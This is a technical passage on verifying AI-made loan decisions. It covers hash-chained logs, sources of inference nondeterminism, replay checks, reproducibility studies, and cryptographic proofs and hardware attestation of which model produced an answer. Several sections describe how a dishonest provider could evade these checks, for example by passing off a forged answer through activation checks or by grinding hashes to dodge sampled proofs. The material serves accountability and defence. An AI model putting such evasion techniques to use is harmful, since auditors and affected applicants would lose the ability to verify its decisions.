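A third party also needs to be sure that the bank has not edited the record. A hash chain protects a whole log with a single value, so the bank does not have to publish a separate commitment for every decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which the hash of each entry covers the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. A checking program recalculates the hashes from the start and reports the first one that does not match.

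Suppose the refused applicant's record is entry 500, and the bank later changes her debt from 12 to 16. The hash of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches the value stored in entry 501. The bank can update entry 501 to match, but that changes entry 501's hash, so the bank would also have to update entry 502 and every entry after it.

However, a bank that controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later one to keep the chain consistent. It can also cut entries off the end, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out about its own log, the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To guard against both, the bank can regularly deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with an outside party. If it does this every midnight, it can change only the current day's records without being detected.

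Chained logs can coexist with a duty to erase personal data. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the chain covers a hash of each input instead of the encrypted input, so the operator can erase the input without breaking the chain. After erasure, the decision and its date remain provable, but nobody can run the decision again.

A hash chain cannot reveal events that were never logged. If the bank refuses someone without logging it, the chain has no entry to check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, excludes completeness from its goals. In an experiment reported in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a separate log outside the software caught all 28.

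The chain also preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. If a clerk typed 30 instead of 36, every hash will match.

Proving misconduct from a log is therefore much easier than proving its absence. One authentic entry and a full list of what the system was allowed to do can be enough to prove that it broke the rules. Proving that it never did requires independent records that would reveal a missing event, because the bank may have left some entries out. In lending, applicants hold some of these records. If each has a signed letter with an entry number, any of them can ask to see that entry.

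### Why the same model can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token and usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A replay can reproduce the random choices if the record includes the random seed. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the output should be identical every time.

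In practice the output still varies. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

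The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions, and their order affects the last digits of its scores.

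The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together (batching), and the software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was when the bank sent her application. A common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) works on many sums at once and they finish unpredictably. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the cause, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result.

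These rounding differences rarely change a token, but one changed token can alter everything after it because the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it. Rounding will seldom change the answer of a model that outputs only "approve" or "refuse", but it has many more chances to do so if the model first reasons for a thousand tokens.

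### Making the runs identical

The direct remedy is to rewrite the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical, but the software runs more slowly. In another test by Thinking Machines Lab, a server that normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, and recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging.

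The slowdown can also affect customers who don't need repeatable output. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and redoes any part that differs. Only requests that must be repeatable need this extra work, and more than half of requests had nothing to redo. A bank could use this method for loan decisions but not for its customer-service chatbot.

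Even the repeatable modes do not always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes in SGLang and a rival program, vLLM, by varying the batch, how the server divided the prompt and whether it reused earlier work. Most configurations passed with a Llama model, but all four configurations showed mismatches in every kind of test with a Gemma model. The tests compared the scores bit by bit, so a mismatch does not necessarily change any words.

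Qin and colleagues built a server with a computer-checked proof that these variations make no difference, and the server passed all 5,488 comparisons. It was faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than SGLang's, and slower than the ordinary modes of both. The proof covers one combination of model, software and hardware, so an auditor with a different GPU may still get different numbers. The proof also does not show that the server runs the model correctly, since a server can repeat the same mistake every time.

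### Accepting small differences: TOPLOC and its successors

An auditor without the provider's exact set-up can compare the two runs approximately. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for customers who pay a company to run an open model and worry that the company will substitute a cheaper one. The check compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing its output.

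1. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values less.
2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial with 128 coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, against 262,000 for the whole layer.
3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the model processes all the tokens at once.
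4. The auditor compares the two sets of activations. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ or if, where the exponents agree, the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average or 8 at the median.

At least 100 exponents matched in honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, and the average mantissa difference never exceeded 6.3. In a test of four models on 2,000 prompts, the check accepted every honest run and rejected every substituted model. It also detected hidden instructions, including one to always praise tacos, and 16-bit arithmetic passed off as 32-bit. But Ong and colleagues set the thresholds using error statistics from their own experiments, so the check may be less accurate on other models. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit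 and 8-bit arithmetic.

The main weakness is that the auditor checks a finished text. A provider can write the answer with a cheaper model, run it once through the promised model and record valid activations. A bank could write a refusal by hand and do the same. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say that such a check proves that an answer can be reconstructed, but not that the model generated it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another attack, which changes the computation enough to alter the answer while keeping the last layer within TOPLOC's thresholds.

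Karvonen and colleagues close the first gap by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed. At temperature T, the model adds T times a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the random numbers and calculates, for each token,

difference = (highest total) − (total for the provider's token)

The difference is zero when both would pick the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time. A handwritten refusal would produce large differences. But the parties have to fix the seed in advance, or the provider could try seeds until one gave the answer it wanted.

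This method needs no stored activations. With about 300 tokens to compare, it almost perfectly separated runs of the promised model from runs of a compressed 4-bit version. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. The method is therefore better suited to checking whether a provider usually runs the promised model than to checking one short refusal.

Karvonen and colleagues also devised a more compact record of activations for faster detection. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version, and the record needed 25% to 75% less data than existing methods such as TOPLOC. But like TOPLOC, it cannot detect a handwritten answer.

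### How many decisions to replay

An auditor does not need to replay every decision. If a bank altered a fraction p of its decisions and a replay exposes any altered one, the chance that n replays chosen at random find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1% altered and 300 replays, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, the same 95% as for the auditor who recalculated 300 scores.

| Share of decisions altered | Chance that 300 replays find one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
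|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.99% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share altered. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 300 replays are about as informative for a bank with ten million decisions as for one with ten thousand. But the sample is of limited use to a single applicant, because it probably won't include her decision.

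The calculation assumes that the log is complete, that the bank could not predict which entries the auditor would choose, and that replays are reliable. If a replay exposes only half of the altered decisions, the 95% falls to 78%. If one in 320 replays of unaltered decisions fails to match, a sample of 300 has a 61% chance of containing at least one such mismatch. An auditor who rejected the log after any mismatch would then reject most honest banks. The auditor would have to measure how often replays of unaltered decisions fail to match, then check whether the bank's mismatch rate is higher.

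### Han's four studies

Han calls the shortfall between the evidence an auditor needs and the evidence a bank has kept the Verifiability Gap. For a decision d and an audit q (who is checking, by what standard and how long afterwards), the gap is

G(d, q) = max(0, ρ(A) − V(d, q))

A is the authority the bank has given the system, ρ(A) is the verification that this authority requires, and V is the verification that the bank's records allow. A system that refuses loans by itself requires more verification than one that summarises files for a loan officer. If V is less than ρ(A), the bank can either keep better evidence or delegate less.

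Han also expresses the gap in bits. If a bank could have reached a refusal in eight equally likely ways that differ in some important respect, it must keep at least three bits to identify which one happened. Meeting this minimum is not enough by itself, since a bank could store gigabytes of irrelevant data. The four studies measure how well systems reproduce their decisions, not the size of the gap itself.

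The first study tested what happens when a provider updates its model. Han wrote 32 cases about credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing, and ran each three times on four Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first, but agreement then fell to 29 of the 32 cases (0.906). Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The cases that changed in the third release were not the ones that changed in the fourth, so the overall figure could not be used to identify which past decisions needed rechecking.

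Providers can also remove the settings that a replay needs. Claude Opus 5, for example, rejects requests to set the temperature to zero. With the temperature at zero, a small Llama model on Han's own machine gave its usual decision in all 320 runs. A hosted Claude Haiku model at the same setting differed once in 320. Opus 5, on its default settings, differed once in 960, when it referred an applicant it normally approved. Han does not treat these as error rates, but even one exception shows that fixing every available setting does not guarantee the same decision on somebody else's server.

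The second study kept the model and cases the same but varied the number of agents, which are copies of the model that have different roles and pass reports to one another. At temperature zero, a single agent and a team of ten each made the same decisions every time, but they agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. The record should therefore include the arrangement of agents, since it affects decisions as much as a written policy might.

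Han then let the temperature vary and increased the team to 50 agents. Reproducibility, the average share of runs that gave a case's most common decision, fell from 0.912 with one agent to 0.750 with five, then recovered to 0.875 with forty. The recovery was misleading, because the system had begun to treat different cases alike. Han measured this with

D = −Σ qₐ ln qₐ / ln L

where qₐ is the share of cases whose usual decision is a, and L is the number of possible decisions. D is 0 if every case gets the same decision and 1 if the cases are spread evenly. Averaged over the four types of case, it fell from 0.324 with one agent to 0.086 with forty. By then the system escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, some of which it had cleared before.

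The third study used no language models or randomness. Han trained a simple credit model on 5,808 real records, updated it with more data, for 7,745 records in all, and compared the two versions on 1,937 other applicants. They were equally accurate overall but disagreed on 23 people, whose original scores were all within 0.0161 of a threshold. One was the applicant whose estimated risk fell by 0.0092, from 0.5580 to 0.5488. Since the bank denied anyone at 0.55 or above, the old model denied this applicant and the new one referred the case for review.

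Each version gave the same result every time, but the new one could not reproduce the denial. An auditor who replayed 300 of the 1,937 decisions on the wrong version would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one mismatch, even though nobody had tampered with anything. With the old version, Han reproduced the risk of 0.5580 exactly. He also tested the reasons for the denial by changing three factors one at a time, and each change brought the risk below 0.55, as expected from the stated reasons.

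In the fourth study, Han repeated the agent experiment on 32 real applications. The old credit model had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. With 50 agents, a small Llama model denied 30 and referred 2, which gives D = 0.213 with three possible decisions. A larger Llama model referred 30 and denied 2, which gives the same D.

The small model working alone at temperature zero gave the clearest result. It produced the same text in every run, so its reproducibility was 1.000, but it also approved all 32 applicants, including the 12 whom the credit model had denied, so D was 0. Han proves that measuring how consistently a system decides each case cannot detect this failure, because a system that approves everyone is as consistent as one that is always right. An auditor therefore needs at least two cases that should come out differently.

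The replay worked here, because the model did produce those approvals, but a successful replay is not evidence that the decisions were correct. Han's samples are small and the Llama models are weak, so the studies do not show how often banks' systems behave like this. One case is enough, though, to show that a perfectly reproducible system can behave this way.

### Proof drills

A bank can test whether its records are good enough before a court or regulator asks for them. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review, proposes an exercise in which a team must reconstruct one recent case from the records within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse their response to an attack because a written plan may not work in practice.

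The team produces a short file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. It contains:

- a timestamped trail of the input, the output, any human edits and the action taken
- a record of the system in force, including the model version, instructions, settings and approvals for important changes
- the main information behind the outcome and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks they made and any later changes to the system

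In Bouzoukas's example, a firm uses AI to sort customer complaints, and an investigator asks why the system gave a safety complaint low priority. The firm has an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record that links the complaint to the system's output and the final decision. Bouzoukas would treat the missing record as a weakness to fix and retest, without presuming wrongdoing.

The drill does not require the team to run the model again, but doing so would show whether the provider had withdrawn the model or a setting. Who chooses the case also matters, since a bank could pick one with an unusually tidy file. Even if the case is chosen at random, one successful drill is weak evidence. If 10% of a bank's cases have gaps in their records, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and a supervisor would need 29 drills for a 95% chance of finding it.

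## Proving which model produced an answer

To replay a decision, an auditor needs a copy of the model. Companies that sell access to closed models will not hand one over, and a bank may want to keep its own model secret. They can instead support a claim about which model produced an answer by computing a cryptographic proof that anyone can check without the model, or by running the model on secure hardware that signs a statement about the program it ran.

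### The exact claim

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

W stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The input is x, the random seed is r and the output is y. F is the whole procedure that computes y from W, x and r, including every rounding step and the rule for picking tokens. The provider publishes a commitment to W in advance, so the claim concerns one exact set of weights.

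A dishonest provider could exploit any of the four if it were free to choose them.

- The commitment to W has to come from the model's public release. If the server supplied its own, it could commit to a cheaper model and prove, truthfully, that it ran that one.
- The input x has to include any hidden instructions that the provider puts before the user's text, since these can change the answer.
- The seed r has to be outside the provider's control, as in a replay with a shared seed. Sable computes r from a hash that mixes in a random number from the client.
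- The output y has to end where the model ended it. Otherwise a provider could cut "Refuse, unless she has a guarantor" down to "Refuse", and the remaining word would still be genuine.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that catches a wrong product without redoing the multiplication. Take two small matrices, written row by row, and their product:

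A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The auditor picks a short list of random numbers, here r = (1, 2), unrelated to the seed above. Multiplying B by r gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that result gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by r also gives (63, 143), so the auditor accepts. If the provider had changed the 50 in C to 51, multiplying C by r would give (63, 145), and the auditor would reject.

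With matrices this small, the test saves no work. But for matrices with n rows and n columns, the ordinary method of multiplying takes n³ multiplications and the test takes only 3n². If n is 5,000, the ordinary method takes 125 billion multiplications and the test takes 75 million.

The provider must not be able to predict r. If it knew that the auditor would use (1, 2), it could change the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49), because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143. If the auditor picks r at random after the provider has fixed C, a wrong C can pass only by chance. Suppose the errors in a row are d₁ and d₂. The false row passes only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0. If d₁ is not zero, at most one value of r₁ satisfies this equation for any given r₂, and if d₂ is not zero, the same is true of r₂ for any given r₁. So if each number in r comes from p equally likely values, a wrong product passes with probability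 at most 1/p.

### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds's test requires the auditor to have all three matrices, and one of them contains the secret weights. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment to the weights does not by itself let an auditor multiply them by r. The sumcheck protocol, from the early 1990s, avoids this problem by letting a provider prove the total of a long list of committed numbers while the auditor does very little work.

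Suppose the provider has committed to a table with 3 and 5 in row 0 and 2 and 7 in row 1, and claims that the four numbers add up to 17. The protocol extends the table past its edges in straight lines. From row 0 to row 1, the first number falls by 1 and the second rises by 2, so row 4 would contain −1 and 13.

1. The provider states the totals of the two rows, 8 and 9. The auditor confirms that they add up to 17.
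2. The auditor picks a row number at random, say 4. The row totals rise by 1 per row, so row 4 should add up to 12.
3. The provider states the two numbers in row 4, −1 and 13. The auditor confirms that they add up to 12.
4. The auditor picks a column number at random, say 3. The numbers in row 4 rise by 14 per column, so column 3 should contain −1 + 3 × 14 = 41.
5. The provider proves that the committed table, extended in this way, has 41 in row 4 and column 3. Special commitments allow it to prove one such value without sending the table.

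To falsely claim a total of 18, the provider would have to misstate a row total, for example by giving 8 and 10. Row 4 would then have to add up to 16 instead of 12, so the provider would have to lie about that row too. Each false value requires another until the last step, where the false value conflicts with the commitment. The provider avoids detection only if the auditor happens to pick the one row or column where the false line crosses the true one.

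Each round halves the remaining table, so a sum of a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, and the protocol handles it the same way, except that the provider sends curves instead of straight lines. The proof works backwards from the model's last layer to the prompt. At each layer, a claim about the output becomes a claim about that layer's weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output.

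The auditor does not have to be present. The provider can derive each "random" number from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the provider cannot know the row number before it has fixed the row totals. The exchange then becomes a file that anyone can check later. A cheating provider could still make many attempts offline, changing something each time to get new random numbers, so the chance of success per attempt has to be extremely small. Solberg calculates about 1 in 10³¹ for Sable, including the effect of a computing puzzle that slows each attempt.

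### Lookups and whole numbers

Besides adding and multiplying, a language model takes exponentials, rescales rows of numbers and rounds results, and these steps are hard to express as sums and products. The usual solution is a public table that lists the correct output for each possible input. The provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Sable makes 108 billion lookups in a table with 67 million rows.

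The provider proves together that all the pairs are in the table. It turns each pair into a single number a and adds up the fractions 1/(Z − a), where Z is random. It then does the same for the rows of the table, multiplying each row's fraction by the number of times it used that row. If the two totals match, every pair almost certainly came from the table.

All this arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, which keeps the numbers small but creates two loopholes. With the prime 7, for example, 3 × 4 leaves a remainder of 5, so a provider could pass off 5 as the product. Seven copies of the same false fraction would also add up to a multiple of 7, which counts as zero, so they would not change the total. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. To close the first loophole, its proofs limit the size of the values so that no result, honest or dishonest, can wrap around the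 prime. To close the second, they split the 108 billion lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer lookups than the prime.

The provider also has to convert the model to whole numbers, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition and F would have no single correct output to prove. Whole-number sums are the same in any order. Sable stores the weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127 and fixes a rule for every rounding step. The converted model is slightly different, and the provider has to use it to serve customers because a proof about it does not cover answers from the original.

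### FlashProve and Sable

In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai built Sable. Per weight and token, FlashProve takes about 1/50 of zkLLM's time, and Sable takes between 1/64 and 1/40 on its main test model. Newer GPUs account for part of the gain.

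The figures for FlashProve come mainly from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights |
| Proving time on one GPU | About 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for one request of 4,096 tokens |
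| GPU time compared with ordinary use of the model | 72 to 94 times as much | About 90 times as much, or 50 times as much as Sable's own slower server |
| Proof size | 19 MB per request | 141 MB |
| Checking time on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What the proof covers | One token by default | Every generated token |
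| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

An overhead of 70 to 90 times is too high for proving every chatbot reply, but not for proving loan decisions. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is very little compared with the value of a loan. A bank that has kept the input and the seed could compute the proof only if an applicant objects.

FlashProve takes less time per request when it proves requests in batches. Razzaq reports that a single request takes about a minute to prove, at 17 tokens a second, while 24 requests together take roughly nine seconds each. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

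By default, a FlashProve proof checks only that one token is the model's top choice after a given text. This is enough if a bank's model answers with the single word "approve" or "refuse". If the model first writes a page of reasoning, the bank can use an optional mode that checks every token, but against a looser standard than being the top choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling, so a customer whose provider runs the model at a temperature above zero cannot confirm that the provider sampled honestly. FlashProve also accepts an answer that the provider cut short.

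Sable checks every generated token, the random sampling and the point where the answer ends. But each proof reveals some of the numbers inside the computation, including a few of the weights. Solberg calculates that anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model. This does no harm if the model is already public, and published weights have the advantage that anyone can recompute the commitment from them. But a bank with a secret model would gradually reveal it. If the bank proved several applications together, Sable's proofs could also expose one applicant's file to another, because whoever checks the proof needs all the prompts.

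Both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, which differs from the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different top token from the original 14% of the time. FlashProve's version did so 7% of the time on one set of text and 9% on another. These changes often don't affect the final answer. Sable's version answered 81.8% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original. On school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0%, compared with 88.6% for the original.

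Small errors can still change how a model behaves. Solberg also converted Qwen3-32B to whole numbers and gave both versions 1,319 mathematics problems. The original began to think aloud in 92 answers, and the whole-number version did so in 527. Anyone who has tested the original for accuracy or safety therefore has to test the converted model too before relying on the results.

FlashProve remains a research prototype. Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

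### Whether the code matches the theory

A proof system can be sound in theory and still accept false claims because of a programming error. FlashProve tries to reduce this risk with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. It proves in Lean that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also includes a slow checking program, written in Lean, and proves that this program accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. A faster C++ program, which most people would use, agreed with the slow one on every test proof.

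Pogorelec reports that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs) and that the team does not promise that all three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they describe the intended protocol. The C++ program has only passed tests, which can miss errors that nobody thought to check for.

The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified either, but this matters less to an auditor because a bug in it cannot make a sound checking program accept a false claim. A bug could still stop an honest provider from producing a valid proof, or leak the weights that the proof should hide.

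### Proving only part of the computation

A provider can save time by committing to the whole computation and proving a random sample of it. Lim and Yong did this with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, using the proof system described in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). They divided the computation into 163 chunks. The provider first commits to the numbers that pass between chunks, and only then learns which chunks it has to prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161.

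Generating the proof took 21 minutes on a large computer without a GPU. The proof was under 5 MB, and a verifier without the weights could check it in 46 seconds. But if exactly one of the 161 chunks is false, checking three random chunks has only a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of finding it. Checking 20 would raise the chance to 12%. If the same chunk were false in every answer, an auditor who checked three random chunks per answer would need 160 answers for a 95% chance of catching it.

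Sampling works much better against a provider that runs a cheaper model throughout, because nearly every chunk is false and almost any sample finds one. It works badly for a refused applicant, because a provider might have to falsify only one or two chunks to change her answer, and nobody may ever check that decision again.

As in Freivalds's test, the provider must not be able to predict which chunks will be checked. If a hash of the provider's own commitments selects them, the provider can falsify a chunk, see whether the hash selects it, and if so try again with slightly different commitments. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small older model, so a falsified computation that would escape only one sample in a thousand would get through after about 12.5 seconds. A full proof can safely use a hash because each attempt has such a small chance of success, but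 with a small sample that chance is often large. To prevent this, Lim and Yong propose that an outside service record a single set of commitments for each request before anyone draws the random number that selects the chunks.

The prototype also lacks two protections a real service would need. It does not hide the model's weights, and it uses test parameters that might let whoever generated them forge proofs.

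*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces full proofs with random checks. The provider commits to a record of the computation with a tree of hashes, then opens only the entries along randomly chosen paths through it. In tests on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, this avoided the minutes of proving time that full proofs took.

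*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is separate from Anthropic's project despite its name, uses sampling to avoid converting the model to whole numbers. Song objects that full proofs such as zkLLM and FlashProve rely on converted models, which providers do not normally run. An honest provider that answers with its ordinary floating-point model cannot produce a proof if the converted model would have answered differently. In Song's design, the ordinary model runs unchanged while the server records its intermediate results. The provider later proves that randomly chosen steps are correct to within the rounding error expected of a single step. Song tested the error limits on 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication from honest runs, and none exceeded them.

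Checking only samples gives a weaker guarantee. On its default settings, the check is designed to catch a provider only if at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. At that level, each sample has at least an even chance of hitting something false, so the probability that 105 samples all miss is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of success. Song applies this separately to three groups of steps, for 315 samples in total. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would require 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

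Those settings suit a customer who worries that an AI company is quietly using a cheaper model for whole requests. They would not protect the loan applicant, because changing one word from "approve" to "refuse" in a long answer is far below the limit. Song says the system may not catch small changes to the output. The evidence on speed also comes mainly from small models. A proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, even though using an outside random source reduced the number of samples needed to 153.

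### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation avoids the extra computation needed to prove the arithmetic, because the model runs normally and a security chip certifies which software is running. The process has four steps.

1. When the server starts, the chip records a hash of the software that loads. This value is called a measurement. If the software also hashes the model's weights and adds the result, the measurement covers both.
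2. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key that never leaves it. It includes a fresh random number from the auditor, so the provider cannot reuse an old statement.
3. The auditor compares the measurement with a published value for the approved software and model.
4. The auditor checks a certificate in which the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips.

These steps identify what is on the server but do not link it to a particular answer. To make that link, the measured software must also sign each prompt and answer with a key that only it can use. The refused applicant could then show a court that the approved software produced her refusal.

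Companies already use attestation, mostly to protect data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes servers that can read customers' encrypted data only after attestation shows they are trustworthy. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Google withholds credentials from its Private AI Compute servers unless their attestation matches the company's internal reference values.

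That arrangement helps Google detect tampering with a server, but it helps outsiders much less. If the reference values are internal, only Google can make the comparison. Even a published value is a hash, which does not reveal whether the software contains a rule that refuses everyone from certain postcodes. Someone the applicant trusts has to inspect the software and confirm that it produces that hash.

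Song objects that attestation moves trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose master keys and built-in software have to be secure. The chip must also not leak secrets through side effects such as timing. A cryptographic proof avoids these problems. Still, a loan applicant may be better off trusting the manufacturer than the bank, because the manufacturer has no interest in whether she gets the loan. The objection is stronger when the parties are governments, since the manufacturer may be subject to the laws of one of them. The provider also usually has physical access to the machine, which may allow it to break the protections.

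### Tying the tested model to the one in use

An outside evaluator who tests a model for safety has no ordinary way to confirm that customers later get the same model. Attestation can make this possible. The evaluator records the server's measurement during the tests and publishes it with the results. A customer or regulator can then request a fresh attestation from the live server and compare its measurement with the published one. With a cryptographic proof, they would compare the commitments to the weights instead.

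*AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving which model produced an answer looks technically feasible and commercially valuable. AI companies have their own reason to want this proof, since it would also reveal an insider who had tampered with a model after its release.

If the measured values differ, the test results may no longer apply. The change could be trivial, such as a security update to the server software, but the evaluator would have to find out. If the values match, that shows only that the measured parts are the same. Two services with identical weights can behave very differently if only one is instructed to refuse dangerous requests. For the test results to carry over, the measurement therefore has to include those instructions, along with any filters and tools that affect the answers.

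### Valid proofs of bad answers

A proof of origin or an attestation is still valid if a clerk typed the wrong income or the committed formula penalises certain postcodes. Showing that the formula treats groups of applicants fairly requires a separate proof.

When Lim and Yong converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to whole numbers, their first version produced nonsense because it rounded some internal values too coarsely. They fixed it by keeping about 24 bits for those values instead of 12. The proof system would not have detected the fault, because the broken model was as precisely defined as the repaired one. Each line of nonsense could have come with a valid proof of origin.

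## Proving facts about a confidential model

A bank can keep its model secret and still prove some claims about the model as a whole, starting with the modest claim that the bank judged everyone by the same rule. An applicant could not learn how the model treats people in general from proofs of origin alone, even if every refusal came with a valid one.

Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms*, call this procedural regularity. Each applicant should know that the bank used the same procedure for her as for everyone else, and that nobody designed it to disadvantage her in particular. They break this down into four guarantees:

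- The same rule produced every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed the whole rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew who the applicants would be.
- Each decision can be reproduced from the rule and the inputs.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

The timing of the commitment matters because a rule that looks general can still single someone out. If a tax authority gives extra weight to returns from people with a certain postcode, gender and birth month, the rule may fit only one person. A corrupt authority could also guess what that person's return will contain and tailor the rule to it, but this is harder if it has to commit to the rule long before any returns arrive.

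A zero-knowledge proof can show that each decision came from the committed rule. Since the commitment is public, two applicants can confirm that the bank used the same rule for both, without learning what it is. Comparing commitments also shows whether the rule in use is the one an inspector approved. Kroll and colleagues report this kind of substitution in voting, where US jurisdictions have often used updated, uncertified software in place of the certified version.

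A bank can also prove simple properties of its rule, such as that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender were reversed. The software runs the decision twice, and the proof covers both runs. But the loan formula passes this test even if it approves fewer women, because it has no entry for gender. Procedural regularity also doesn't make a rule good policy.

### Proving an approval ratio

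An auditor has to compare a model's decisions to find out how it affects different groups. Suppose the auditor commits to a dataset of 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and a bank's secret model approves 60 in one group and 45 in the other. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. The bank can prove that its committed model made these decisions on the committed dataset without revealing any of the model's weights.

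That establishes the ratio only for those 200 people. If the auditor drew them at random from real applicants, the ratio among all applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.98 (a 95% confidence interval). If somebody picked them by hand, the auditor can't use the proof to estimate the ratio among real applicants.

It also leaves open whether this ratio is the right measure. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, point out that one can measure unequal approval by a ratio or a difference, and that choosing between them is a normative question. The two can give very different impressions:

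| Approved out of 100 in each group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
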